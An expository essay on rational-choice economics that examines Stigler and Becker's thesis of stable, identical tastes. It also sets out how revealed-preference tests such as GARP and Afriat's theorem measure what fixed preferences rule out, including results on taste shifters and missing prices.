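# Stable and identical preferences as the source of content in rational-choice explanation

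## Preferences, constraints and the charge that maximization explains everything

Rational-choice explanation accounts for what people do by assuming that each person picks the option they rank highest among those open to them. Economists rely on it most, though political scientists and sociologists have applied it to voting, crime and marriage. Each explanation has two parts, preferences and constraints. Preferences, also called tastes here, are a person's ranking of the things they could have or do. Constraints are whatever limits those options, such as prices, income, time, skill and technology.

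An outsider can usually see at least some of a person's constraints, such as prices, but cannot see their preferences directly. Critics have therefore long complained that if economists may attribute preferences to people after seeing what they did, the claim that people maximize fits every possible action. The usual reply is that economists must hold preferences fixed. Whether this reply works depends on what "fixed" means and on whether real preferences are stable enough to support the assumption.

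### What a utility function represents

A shopper has a weekly sum *m* to spend on tea and coffee. If tea costs *p* a packet and coffee costs *q*, she can afford any combination of *x* packets of tea and *y* of coffee for which *px* + *qy* ≤ *m*. That inequality is her constraint. Her preferences rank the combinations, and the hypothesis is that she buys the one she ranks highest among those she can afford. If the price of tea rises, she can no longer afford some combinations. The economist then works out what she will buy, and this prediction depends on her ranking staying the same.

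Constraints need not involve money. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker (1976) counts a patient's time in the waiting room as part of the price of seeing a doctor, so longer waits should reduce demand for doctors' services just as higher fees would.

Economists write the ranking as a utility function *u*, which assigns each option a number so that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. The numbers show only the order of the options. If the shopper ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, 900, 5 and −40 work as well as 3, 2 and 1, so it makes no sense to say that tea gives her three times the utility of water. A utility function can exist only if the ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she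 ranks A at least as high as C. For choices among gambles, economists use a richer function in which the gaps between the numbers also matter, but they derive it from a ranking too.

The word "utility" is left over from an earlier theory. Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, still defined a thing's total utility as the pleasure or other benefit it yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* traces how economists gave that idea up. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should therefore compare only more and less. John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in 1934 and dropped quantities of utility altogether. So a modern economist who describes somebody as maximizing utility need not mean that the person seeks pleasure or is selfish. A woman who gives half her wages to famine relief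 maximizes her utility if that is the option she ranks highest.

### Inferring preferences from choices

If economists can't observe preferences directly, they have to identify them through something they can observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Economists call this the revealed preference approach. Its simplest rule is that if a person takes tea when she could have had coffee, tea counts as at least as good as coffee in her ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never accepted the radical version, in which a preference is just a pattern of choice. They treat preferences as states of mind and choices as evidence for them. For things without states of mind, such as the machines, plants and institutions the entry lists, one can speak only of a ranking that an observer has reconstructed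 from behaviour.

On either reading, a single choice is always consistent with maximization, because some ranking puts whatever the shopper takes first. To find an inconsistency, an observer needs at least two choices and a rule connecting them. The best-known rule is the weak axiom of revealed preference. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains it, somebody who once took *x* although *y* was on offer may not, "on a different occasion", take *y* while *x* is still available. Applying the axiom therefore means comparing choices a person makes at different times and assuming that her ranking is the same at both.

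### The charge of emptiness

Suppose the shopper buys tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, with the same prices and the same money in her purse. An economist can still defend the hypothesis that she maximizes by saying that she wanted tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. If she had bought tea on both days, the economist could have said that she wanted tea both times. If she had bought nothing on Tuesday, the economist could have said that she wanted to keep her money.

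For each day *t*, we can define a utility function *u<sub>t</sub>* that gives 1 to whatever she bought that day and 0 to everything else she could have bought. Her purchase on day *t* then maximizes *u<sub>t</sub>*, and the same construction works for any record of purchases by anyone. The claim that on each day she maximizes some utility function therefore rules out no record, and it can't be used to predict what she will do on Wednesday.

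In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) considered a person who chooses *x* over *y* and then promptly does the reverse. The revealed-preference theorist must conclude that "either you are inconsistent or your preferences are changing." Inconsistency would refute the theory and a change of preference would not, but the two choices look the same in both cases. Sen called the result a "remarkably mute theory". He agreed with Samuelson that the theory is not meaningless, since people's choices can violate its consistency requirement, but he thought violations were hard to establish in practice. People like variety, so the proper unit of choice may be a whole week of drinks rather than one cup. And the more time passes between two choices, the harder it is to tell inconsistency from a new taste. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who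 thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it plainly false.

Defenders of the economic approach accepted much of this diagnosis. Becker saw the assumption of stable preferences as a guard against the temptation of "simply postulating" whatever shift in preferences would explain away a failed prediction. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that pleasure and pain govern everything people do. Becker thought Bentham's arguments were often tautological, partly because he did not keep preferences stable and partly because he cared more about making his theory fit all behaviour than about finding what it ruled out. Robert Michael and Becker had made a similar case in 1973. According to *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs 2016), a survey of economic models of preference change, they argued that social scientists had no developed theory of how preferences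 form, so a model that let tastes change freely could explain any observation and would therefore be uninformative.

### Three separate ways to fix preferences

"Hold preferences fixed" can mean at least three things. Writers on the subject often run them together.

Stability over time is the assumption that one agent has the same preferences at different dates. If the shopper strictly prefers tea to coffee on Monday, she strictly prefers it on Tuesday, so buying coffee on Tuesday at unchanged prices and income counts against the hypothesis. If she is indifferent between the two, she can alternate indefinitely without violating the assumption, so a serious test has to allow for indifference. With longer records and changing prices, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, states exactly which sets of choices one unchanging utility function can fit. Jacobs points out that economists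 can test the stability of preferences and their rationality only together, because a test for one has to assume the other. When a test fails, the economist can therefore choose which of the two assumptions to give up.

Stability across settings is the assumption that the same preferences govern an agent's choices in different domains. If a household has the same attitude to risk in all its decisions, and pays heavily to insure itself against small losses, it should also be wary of volatile shares. The assumption lets an economist use people's choices in one domain to predict their choices in another. Anyone who infers a preference from several choices relies on it to some degree, because the inference requires that the context of each choice made no difference. Context does make a difference in Sen's example of a man who gladly accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when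 offered either tea or cocaine. He may like tea as much as before, but he has learnt something about his host from the second offer. An observer who pooled the two occasions would wrongly conclude that his ranking of "tea" and "go home" had flipped.

Identical tastes is the assumption that different people share the same preferences, so that they behave differently only because their constraints differ. If two shoppers have the same money and face the same prices, but one buys tea and the other coffee, an economist who assumes identical tastes cannot explain this by saying they like different things and has to look for some difference in their circumstances. Elias Khalil gives another example in the encyclopedia article *Tastes*. Unmarried couples in the United States and western Europe now live together without stigma, whereas other cultures, and earlier generations in the same countries,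 punished them. To explain the difference, Khalil would have economists look first not at more humane values but at the contraceptive pill, the welfare state and women's paid work, each of which reduced the disadvantages of living together relative to marriage.

Preferences may be assumed to be stable over time, stable across settings or identical across people, and none of these assumptions implies either of the others. Two sisters, one of whom has drunk only tea since childhood and the other only coffee, have stable but different tastes. If everyone in a population loved sweets at five and bitter drinks at forty, people of the same age would have identical tastes, but nobody's tastes would be stable over time. A man who is timid about his savings and reckless at the racetrack for fifty years has preferences that are stable over time but not across settings. Each assumption therefore needs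 its own evidence. If people give the same answers to a question about risk five years apart, that is some evidence of stability over time. It does not justify predicting their choice of insurance from their choice of shares, or assuming that a poor household and a rich one, or a Japanese and a Brazilian one, would rank the same options alike.

It is still easy to slide from one of these assumptions to another. Becker assumes in a single sentence that preferences do not change much over time and that they do not differ much between rich and poor or between cultures. Khalil separates fixity across people from fixity across time, but he illustrates the first with a person who suddenly starts buying more oranges, which is a case of the second. He would have economists drop the assumption that one person's tastes stay fixed over time but keep, as a first approximation, the assumption that tastes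 are the same across people and cultures.

Even when preferences are held fixed, an economist can still invent a change in constraints to explain a change in behavior. Becker conceded that his approach postulates costs, some of them psychic and hard for outsiders to see, whenever people pass up what looks like a profitable opportunity. He called the move almost tautological and compared it to physicists' postulating unobserved uses of energy to preserve the law of conservation of energy. He thought the important test was whether the completed system yielded predictions. Jacobs is more critical. He argues that, with a complicated enough preference structure, an economist can reconcile any sequence of decisions with stable preferences after the fact. If so, assuming stable preferences adds content only when something also limits the constraints an economist can postulate.

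### Tastes as given data before 1977

For most of the twentieth century economists took tastes as given, without explaining them or insisting that they were constant. Lionel Robbins, whose 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* defined the subject as the study of ends and scarce means, wanted a clear line between economics and psychology, and *Robbins, positivism and the demarcation of economics from psychology* defends that view as still worth taking seriously. Milton Friedman described a division of labour in which the economist traces what follows from given wants, while how people come to have those wants "is the province of the psychologist."

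Marshall had drawn the same distinction decades earlier in discussing the law of diminishing marginal utility, which holds that the more of a thing a person already has, the less he benefits from a little more of it. In his example, a man might pay 10 shillings for a single pound of tea a year if he could get no more. At 2 shillings a pound he buys ten pounds, and he declines an eleventh because it is not worth another 2 shillings to him. The obvious objection is that people who hear good music often come to want more of it, and that misers are seldom satisfied.

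Marshall answered that the law has an "implicit condition" that no time is allowed for the person's character or tastes to change. He therefore did not count music, avarice, ambition, cleanliness and drunkenness as exceptions, because observations of them span a period in which the person changes.

The condition saves the law by restricting it to periods too short for a man's tastes to change. But Marshall gave no rule for how short the period must be, and his own tea drinker makes his purchases over a year. Nor did Marshall assume identical tastes. In his market for tea, some buyers like it more than others, and he relied on large numbers of buyers to even out the differences. He thus held each person's tastes fixed over time but let them differ between people, while Khalil would do the reverse.

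Treating tastes as given is a weaker commitment than treating them as constant. An economist of the older school could accept that a man's taste for music had grown and leave the explanation to psychologists. Stigler and Becker (1977) refused to do so in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, and they began their argument with Marshall's music lover.

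## What Stigler and Becker claimed

The Latin maxim *de gustibus non est disputandum* means that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take it as advice on when to stop arguing. If two friends disagree about an opera because one of them dislikes opera, neither can persuade the other, so they may as well stop. On this reading, Stigler and Becker wrote, tastes are the axioms of a person's behaviour. Others may usefully criticise him for satisfying his desires inefficiently, but not for having them. The state can punish an adult who has a taste for arson, but no argument will change that taste.

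Stigler and Becker preferred to read "de gustibus non est disputandum" as meaning that people do not argue over tastes for the same reason that they do not argue over the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men." In this comparison, they assume that tastes are stable over time and the same for everyone. They do not discuss stability across settings separately, but they assume it when they give a household a single utility function for everything it wants.

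The difference between the two readings matters most when prices and incomes seem unable to explain some behavior. On the traditional reading, an economist concludes that tastes differ and leaves the problem to whoever studies tastes. Stigler and Becker suggest psychologists, anthropologists, phrenologists and sociobiologists, each with a question mark. On their own reading, the economist never concludes this. She keeps looking for a difference in prices or incomes, though they warn that the search may be long and frustrating.

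Stigler and Becker give an example in a footnote. The economist Reuben Kessel suggested that few Jews farm because persecution has often forced Jews to flee, which gives them good reason to invest in business skills and education they can take with them rather than in land. This explanation appeals to a constraint, the risk of losing whatever one can't carry, rather than to a distaste for farming. It can also be tested on other groups with a history of flight, who should avoid investing in land too.

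### A claim about the world and a rule of method

Stigler and Becker defend two theses. The first is the factual claim that tastes are stable over time and similar between people. The second is a rule of method, which tells economists to look for differences in prices and incomes when behaviour differs, rather than settle for a difference in tastes. Neither thesis implies the other. An economist who thinks tastes vary a great deal might still follow the rule because prices are easier to measure, and an economist might give up the search where nobody could observe the relevant costs, even while believing that tastes are the same everywhere.

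Both theses appear on the paper's first page. Stigler and Becker say the choice between the two readings must rest on their "comparative analytical productivities", meaning which yields more useful results. They describe their central task as showing that economists may usefully treat tastes as stable and similar. This is methodological language, since physicists usefully treat planets as points without believing that they are points. But in the next paragraph they put forward the hypothesis that utility maximization can explain widespread or persistent behaviour without the usual proviso that tastes remain the same. They add that nobody can prove this directly, because it is "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic." They soon return to usefulness, claiming not that they are clever enough to explain everything important, but that their approach offers guidance and that no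 other is nearly as general or powerful.

Stigler and Becker state the factual thesis in a weaker and a stronger form. They first say that tastes do not change "capriciously" or differ "importantly" between people, which would allow tastes to change in a regular way with age, say from sweet things to bitter ones. Their comparison of tastes to the Rocky Mountains rules out such changes, as do the paper's formal models, in which the utility function never changes.

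Even the strong version allows people to change their minds about what to do. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2008) took the thesis to be that maximizing expected utility "relative to fixed and universal tastes" provides a general framework for explaining behaviour. He set out three models of preference change. In the first, only new information changes an agent's preferences. The second also lets her prior beliefs change, and the third lets her fundamental desires change as well. Only the third conflicts with fixed tastes. A diner who orders the steak after hearing that the fish is stale has changed her preference between two dishes, but not her underlying desire for a good dinner.

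Economists are still arguing about this. In a 2023 book, David Kreps urged his colleagues to model changing motivations, and reported a warning from one of them that rejecting *de gustibus* would ruin economics. Grüne-Yanoff's 2025 review, *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes*, sorts Kreps's opponents into two groups. "Pragmatists" hold that, in the topics and time spans economists study, the only changes of motivation that matter are those caused by new information. "Reductionists" trace every change of motivation to a stable core of motives and the conditions acting on it. Grüne-Yanoff places Stigler and Becker among the reductionists, and their models support this. Their rule of method also separates them from the pragmatists, because it forbids leaving taste change to psychologists when it becomes important, as a pragmatist can.

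### Which preferences stay fixed

A year before the joint paper, Becker wrote in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* that the assumptions of maximizing behaviour, market equilibrium and stable preferences, used together "relentlessly and unflinchingly", form the heart of the economic approach. By market equilibrium he meant that prices and other market instruments make different people's plans fit together. He credited the combination with many theorems. For example, a higher price for beef leads farmers to raise more cattle, and punishment, which he treated as a tax on crime, reduces crime.

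Becker assumed that people have stable preferences about what he called fundamental aspects of life, such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy, rather than about market goods like oranges, cars or medical care. In the model of household production, which the 1977 paper also uses, people combine market goods with their own time and skill to produce these things. Economists call the results commodities, to distinguish them from market goods. A commodity has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is the cost to the household of producing one more unit.

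Someone who gives up beer and buys running shoes may therefore value pleasure and health exactly as she did before, if her cost of producing one of them has changed. So an economist can't test the thesis just by checking whether her purchases change. Stigler and Becker's comparison of tastes to the Rocky Mountains makes tastes seem easier to observe than they are. Anyone can look at the mountains, but an economist has to infer both a household's taste for prestige and the cost at which the household produces it.

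Becker gave a modest reason for the assumption: economists had contributed little to understanding how preferences form, so they assume that preferences do not change much or differ much. This explains why economists leave the subject alone, but not knowing how tastes form is no evidence that they are stable. In the same chapter, Becker allowed that preferences might evolve slowly and said that sociobiologists were probably analysing them most successfully. In 1977, Stigler and Becker listed sociobiologists alongside phrenologists among those who might explain tastes. They still said they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

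### The argument about content

Near the end of the paper, Stigler and Becker say that economists who keep tastes out of their explanations avoid the "endless degrees of freedom" that tastes provide. In statistics, a model's degrees of freedom are, roughly, the quantities a researcher can adjust to make it fit the data, and a model with enough of them will fit any data.

In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker had given the example of fertility, which rose sharply in the late 1940s and early 1950s and began a prolonged decline a few years later. Some writers attributed the rise to a renewed desire for large families and the decline to a reluctance to be tied down by children. They explained each turn in the birth rate by a separate change in taste, and could have explained a third turn the same way. An economist who attributed the decline to women's rising wages, which make time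 spent on children more costly, would run a greater risk of being proved wrong. She would have to show that wages rose, and she would expect births to fall most where wages rose most.

The general argument goes as follows:

1. With no theory to limit how tastes may differ or change, an economist who invokes them can match any behaviour, as Michael and Becker had argued in 1973.
2. Prices and incomes are more constrained, because theory says which way people respond to them. When something becomes dearer and nothing else changes, people buy less of it.
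3. If tastes are fixed and everyone shares them, only prices and incomes can account for a change or difference in behaviour.
4. Each explanation then has to name a price or income and the direction in which it differs, and it can be wrong about either.

This is a good argument against inventing tastes after the fact, but it does not establish the whole 1977 thesis. Most of it does not depend on identical tastes. Suppose one man loves tea and his neighbour barely tolerates it. If neither man's taste changes, an economist can still predict that both will buy less tea when the price goes up. The economist needs to assume identical tastes only to explain why the two men buy different amounts at the same price.

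The premise that nothing limits explanations by taste is also open to challenge. In *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, Caplan (2003) addressed the common complaint that differences in preferences "explain everything and therefore nothing". He argued that this is correct only if no empirical evidence constrains such explanations. If a researcher measures people's attitudes to risk with a questionnaire and then predicts which of them will buy insurance, she can't afterwards choose the attitudes that fit their behaviour.

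Prices and incomes may constrain an explanation less than the argument requires. The law of demand has a textbook exception. When the price of a staple food rises, a poor household may eat more of it because it can no longer afford meat. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, gave a simple version of Jacobs's objection that an economist can make stable preferences fit any choices. Suppose a person's utility depends on what she consumes, *X*, and on the conditions around her, *E*, so that *U* = *f*(*X*, *E*), and the function *f* never changes. Some part of *E* always differs between two occasions. If she picks steak over fish on one visit to a restaurant and fish over steak on the next, a defender of fixed preferences can attribute the switch to something that changed in between, such as a television report about mad cow disease.

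Hodgson correctly concludes that Becker's predictions all depend on assumptions beyond utility maximization, but the predictions of most scientific theories also depend on added assumptions. Hodgson recognises this when he likens his argument to the thesis that no hypothesis can be tested alone. Whether anyone can check the added assumptions matters more. For example, a television report about mad cow disease is much easier to check than a psychic cost that only the diner feels.

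### The boldest claim and the most modest

In their conclusion, Stigler and Becker make their strongest claim, that no significant behaviour "has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes." They say such assumptions have been a convenient crutch for economists whose analysis has bogged down. Just before the quoted sentence, they admit that they have not considered systematic differences in tastes by wealth or other classifications. Their four case studies (addiction, habit, advertising and fashion) mostly concern apparent changes of taste over time, so the paper contains little evidence for its claim about differences between people.

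A single good counterexample would refute the claim, and Becker may have supplied one himself twenty years earlier, in a 1957 book that analysed discrimination in pay and hiring. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled that he had used "discrimination coefficients" to represent the effect of race, sex and other personal characteristics on people's tastes. These tastes differ between employers, and whether unprejudiced employers eventually drive prejudiced ones out of business depends partly on the distribution of tastes for discrimination among potential employers.

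Becker's theory takes prejudice as given, and without prejudice it would predict no wage gap between equally productive black and white workers. A defender of the 1977 claim could answer that constraints provide most of the explanation, because Becker showed that the gap can be much smaller than the prejudice behind it if many companies can efficiently specialise in employing black workers. But assuming prejudice still seems to have "illuminated" the gap in any reasonable sense of the word.

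A few lines after the bold claim, Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis "trivial", because it merely asserts that economists should apply standard economic logic as widely as they can. They also call it demanding, because it urges economists not to leave hard problems to other disciplines. Both descriptions suit the rule of method, which is about what economists should do and makes no claim about anyone's tastes. "Trivial" does not suit the statement that tastes are the same to all men, because that is a substantive claim about tastes.

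### Whether success shows that tastes are stable

Stigler and Becker thought they could support their assumption persuasively only by showing how much it explains. They called this "proof by accomplishment" and counted all of successful economic theory in the assumption's favour. This is sensible support for the rule of method, because if looking for prices and incomes keeps turning up good explanations, economists should keep looking for them.

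The success of explanations based on prices supports the rule of looking at prices first more than it supports the factual thesis that tastes are stable. A mechanic who always checks the battery first has a good rule if batteries are quick to check and often at fault, even if most breakdowns have some other cause. Similarly, economists can have good reason to look at prices first even if tastes vary a great deal, because prices are easier to observe and governments can change them. A successful explanation is evidence that tastes are stable only to the extent that it would have been less likely if tastes were unstable.

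By this standard the law of demand counts for little. In 1962 Becker described consumers who have no preferences and pick a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely. Suppose each has £12 to divide between tea and coffee. If tea is £2 a packet, they can buy anything from no packets to six, so they buy three on average. At £4 they can buy at most three, and the average falls to one and a half. A shopper with *m* to spend on tea at price *p* buys *m*/(2*p*) packets on average, which falls as *p* rises. This result requires the random rule to stay the same when the price changes, but the rule is not a preference.

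Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2021) extended the point by proving that, for an important class of random choice rules, the law of demand still holds on average for normal goods (those that people buy more of as they grow richer), provided that consumers dismiss options that are plainly worse than others. We should therefore expect demand curves to slope downward whether or not shoppers have stable tastes. Becker himself noted in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* that the law of demand does not require maximization. A fairer test of the theory compares it with a specific rival. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that do this, with random choice as the alternative hypothesis.

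The rule also biases the record that is supposed to support the thesis. An economist who follows it never concludes that tastes differ. She either finds a difference in prices or incomes or treats the problem as unsolved. Stigler and Becker list several phenomena they could not explain, including inflation and the rarity of polygynous families in modern societies, and treat them as work still to be done. Becker had likewise written in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* that the limited success of the approach on subjects such as war was "plainly the result of limited effort and not lack of relevance." He may have been right about war, but if every failure is attributed to limited effort while successes are counted as support, the record can't provide evidence against the thesis.

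Becker reported a more informative success from Michael Grossman's work on health. Educated people tend to be healthier, and Grossman's explanation was that education makes people better at producing health, which lowers its shadow price. The theory then implies that more educated people will have better health and spend less on medical care, and Becker said that the available evidence agreed. This counts against the simple explanation by taste. If educated people were healthier only because they cared more about their health, one would expect them to spend more on medical care. The evidence still doesn't show that educated and uneducated people value health equally, because they could differ in both skill and taste.

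## How much testable content stable preferences supply

Stigler and Becker argued informally that economists can fit any behaviour if they are free to vary tastes, but not if they hold tastes fixed. Economists have worked out exactly what each assumption rules out when the evidence is a record of what somebody bought and the prices she faced. Stable tastes rule out some of these records, but fewer than one might expect, and they may rule out none if even one price is missing.

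### Two purchases that no fixed tastes can explain

Suppose tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and a shopper buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. Later tea costs £2 and coffee £1, and she buys 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee.

| Bundle | Cost at date 1 (tea £1, coffee £2) | Cost at date 2 (tea £2, coffee £1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tea, 4 coffee | £10 (her purchase) | £8 |
| 4 tea, 2 coffee | £8 | £10 (her purchase) |

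At the first date she could have bought the second bundle and had £2 left over. If she would always like a little more of something, she could have afforded something better than the second bundle, and the first bundle, which she bought, was at least as good as that. So she ranked the first bundle strictly above the second. By the same reasoning, at the second date she ranked the second strictly above the first. No single ranking can place each bundle strictly above the other, so no fixed utility function fits her purchases.

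The argument needs the assumption that the consumer would always like a little more of something, which economists call non-satiation. Without it, economists could say that she is indifferent between all bundles, so anything she buys maximizes her utility.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, set out the general rule. A bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. It is revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons links the two, so if she chose A over B and B over C, A is revealed preferred to C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, she never bought B when A cost strictly less. Because the rule says "strictly", she can buy either bundle when they cost the same if she is indifferent between them. The rule uses chains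 because three or more purchases can be inconsistent together even when no two of them conflict.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that some fixed, non-satiated utility function fits a finite record of prices and purchases exactly when the record satisfies GARP. He also gave an equivalent condition in numbers. Write *q<sub>t</sub>* for the bundle she bought at date *t*, *p<sub>t</sub>* for the prices, and *p<sub>t</sub>* · *q* for the cost of a bundle at those prices. The record passes if one can find a number *U<sub>t</sub>* and a positive number *λ<sub>t</sub>* for each date so that, for every pair of dates *s* and *t*,

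*U<sub>s</sub>* − *U<sub>t</sub>* ≤ *λ<sub>t</sub>* *p<sub>t</sub>* · (*q<sub>s</sub>* − *q<sub>t</sub>*).

*U<sub>t</sub>* is her utility from her purchase at date *t*, and *λ<sub>t</sub>* is the marginal utility of income, the extra utility another pound would have brought her. The inequality comes from diminishing returns. If each further packet is worth less to her than the last, switching from *q<sub>t</sub>* to *q<sub>s</sub>* can't raise her utility by more than the change in quantities valued at the marginal utilities at *q<sub>t</sub>*. If she is maximizing utility, those marginal utilities equal *λ<sub>t</sub>* times the prices.

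In the example, the two inequalities are *U*<sub>2</sub> − *U*<sub>1</sub> ≤ −2*λ*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>1</sub> − *U*<sub>2</sub> ≤ −2*λ*<sub>2</sub>. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible because both *λ*s are positive.

So two purchases can refute the hypothesis of maximization with stable tastes, but for this kind of data its only testable content is GARP. Afriat showed that any record that satisfies GARP also fits a utility function that is continuous, increases with every good and has diminishing returns. No record of purchases at fixed prices can therefore test those further properties, though textbooks routinely assume them.

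### Letting one taste change

Now suppose the shopper's taste for tea changes between the two dates. At the first date, her utility from *x* packets of tea and *y* of coffee is ln *x* + 4 ln *y*, where the logarithms make each extra packet worth less than the one before. With £10 to spend at the first date's prices, she does best to buy 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. By the second date she likes tea more, and her utility is ln *x* + 4 ln *y* + 3.75*x*. She now does best to buy 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. She maximizes utility at both dates, so her purchases no longer refute the claim that she is a maximizer.

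Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, studied taste changes of this form. In their model utility at date *t* is *v*(*q*) + *α<sub>t</sub>x*, where *v* never changes, *x* is the quantity of one chosen good, and the taste shifter *α<sub>t</sub>* may take a different value at each date. Afriat's inequalities become

*v<sub>s</sub>* − *v<sub>t</sub>* + *α<sub>t</sub>*(*x<sub>s</sub>* − *x<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ *λ<sub>t</sub>* *p<sub>t</sub>* · (*q<sub>s</sub>* − *q<sub>t</sub>*),

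with the further condition that *α<sub>t</sub>* is no greater than *λ<sub>t</sub>* times the price of the chosen good, so that more of it never lowers *v*. If every *α<sub>t</sub>* is zero, these are Afriat's inequalities again. In the example, setting *α*<sub>1</sub> to zero and adding the two inequalities now gives *α*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>, which plenty of numbers satisfy.

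Adams and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that a changing taste for one good can account for any finite set of prices and purchases, provided the quantity of that good is different in every period. This holds even though no other taste may change and the changing taste may not affect the rate at which the shopper would trade any two of the other goods.

### Why a taste shift works like a price

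The proof depends on treating a change of taste as a change of price. When the shopper has chosen her best bundle, one more packet of tea would bring her exactly *λ<sub>t</sub>* times its price in utility. Part of that utility comes from *v* and part is the shifter *α<sub>t</sub>*. Moving *α<sub>t</sub>* to the other side shows that the part from *v* equals *λ<sub>t</sub>* times

virtual price = actual price − *α<sub>t</sub>* / *λ<sub>t</sub>*.

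So somebody whose tastes had never changed would have bought the same bundle at this virtual price, given a budget just large enough to pay for it. Economists first developed virtual prices to analyse rationing. In the logarithmic example *λ*<sub>2</sub> is 2, so the virtual price of tea at the second date is 2 − 3.75/2, or 12½p. If tea cost 12½p and coffee £1, a shopper with the old tastes and £2.50 to spend would buy the same bundle, 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee.

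Any other virtual price of tea below £1 would also remove the contradiction. If tea had cost *π* pounds at the second date, her purchase would have cost 4*π* + 2 pounds and the first bundle 2*π* + 4. When *π* is below 1, the first bundle costs more than her purchase, so her not choosing it reveals nothing about how she ranks the two. At exactly £1, the two cost the same and the contradiction remains.

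The general proof makes the virtual price of the chosen good very high instead of low. If tea is expensive enough at every date, a bundle's cost depends almost entirely on how much tea it contains. Each purchase is then revealed preferred to every bundle with less tea and to no bundle with more. In a cycle, the amount of tea would have to fall at every step and still return to where it started. This is impossible, so there are no cycles and GARP holds.

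The proof fails when the quantity of the chosen good repeats. Suppose the shopper also bought one packet of salt at each date, and economists may explain her purchases only by a changing taste for salt. Any virtual price they give salt adds the same amount to the cost of both bundles, so it cancels out. At each date she still passed over a bundle that was £2 cheaper, so the refutation stands. For any group of periods with the same quantity of the chosen good, the choices among the other goods must satisfy GARP by themselves. This matters when a person stops buying the chosen good, because its quantity is then zero in many periods.

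### Prices and goods that nobody observes

Adams and colleagues were extending a result about missing prices from Varian (1988), *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*. Varian asked what maximization implies when an economist knows how much of every good a consumer bought but not the price of one of them. He found that if the quantity of that good is never the same twice, maximization with perfectly stable tastes imposes "no restrictions whatsoever" on the observed choices. If the economist knows the good's price but not its quantity, there are no restrictions whether or not the quantity repeats. Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found a mistake in Varian's proof of the second result and supplied a correct proof.

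An economist who holds tastes fixed but may assume any value for one good's unobserved price can therefore fit exactly the same records as an economist who may assume any taste for that good. Stigler and Becker argued for fixing tastes because prices are harder to adjust after the fact. That is true of prices on a supermarket shelf, but household production explains behaviour by shadow prices that no market quotes, so something else must constrain what the economist can assume about them.

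One way to restore testable content is to limit what the shopper could have spent on the good whose price is missing. Suppose she bought one packet of salt at the first date and two at the second, and nobody recorded its price. Her tastes can have been stable only if salt cost more than £2 a packet at the first date, because otherwise she could have afforded the second bundle then. If an economist can show that she spent no more than £2 on salt at that date, her purchases again refute the hypothesis of stable tastes. Varian gives nearly the same example with bundles half the size, and he proves in general that a ceiling on spending on the missing good can restore some content.

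Data on purchases usually lack some prices, because people save for things they will buy later and economists seldom observe those plans. Studies of shopping data usually deal with this by assuming separability, which means that a person's ranking of bundles of the observed goods doesn't depend on how much she has of anything else. Varian concluded that tests on part of a consumer's purchases are tests of separability rather than of maximization. A shopper whose taste for coffee depends on how much sleep she expects to get could fail such a test even if her preferences are stable.

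Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, replace separability with the assumption that a consumer weighs the benefit of the observed goods against the disutility of spending money on them. She then prefers one set of prices to another if the bundle she bought at the second would have cost less at the first. The shopper's second bundle would have cost £8 instead of £10 at the first date's prices, so she should prefer those prices. Her first bundle would have cost £8 instead of £10 at the second date's prices, so she should prefer those. These preferences contradict each other whatever else she bought, but the contradiction depends on an assumption about money as well as on stable tastes.

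### When budgets hardly cross

Even when every price is observed, a record may pass GARP because the shopper's budgets made a violation almost impossible. Suppose she had more than £20 to spend at the second date. She could then have afforded everything she could afford at the first, and any purchase that used up her second budget would have been too expensive before. No pair of purchases could violate GARP, however much her tastes had changed.

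This happens in real data when incomes grow faster than relative prices change. Alston and Chalfant (1992), in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, describe this problem in studies of whether people have lost their taste for beef. In annual American figures, they had found 581 comparisons in which consumers could still have afforded an earlier year's meat, but only 73 in which they could already have afforded a later year's. A direct contradiction requires both to be true of the same pair of years.

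Alston and Chalfant also adapt an example from Gross in which budgets cross but a complete reversal of taste is barely detectable. A consumer with $10,000 spends a tenth of it on one good and nine tenths on another, and later does the opposite, while both prices stay close to $100. Each bundle costs about 0.8 per cent less than the budget at the other date's prices, so the two purchases violate the axiom. If she had bought 90.81 units of the first good at the later date instead of 90, there would have been no violation.

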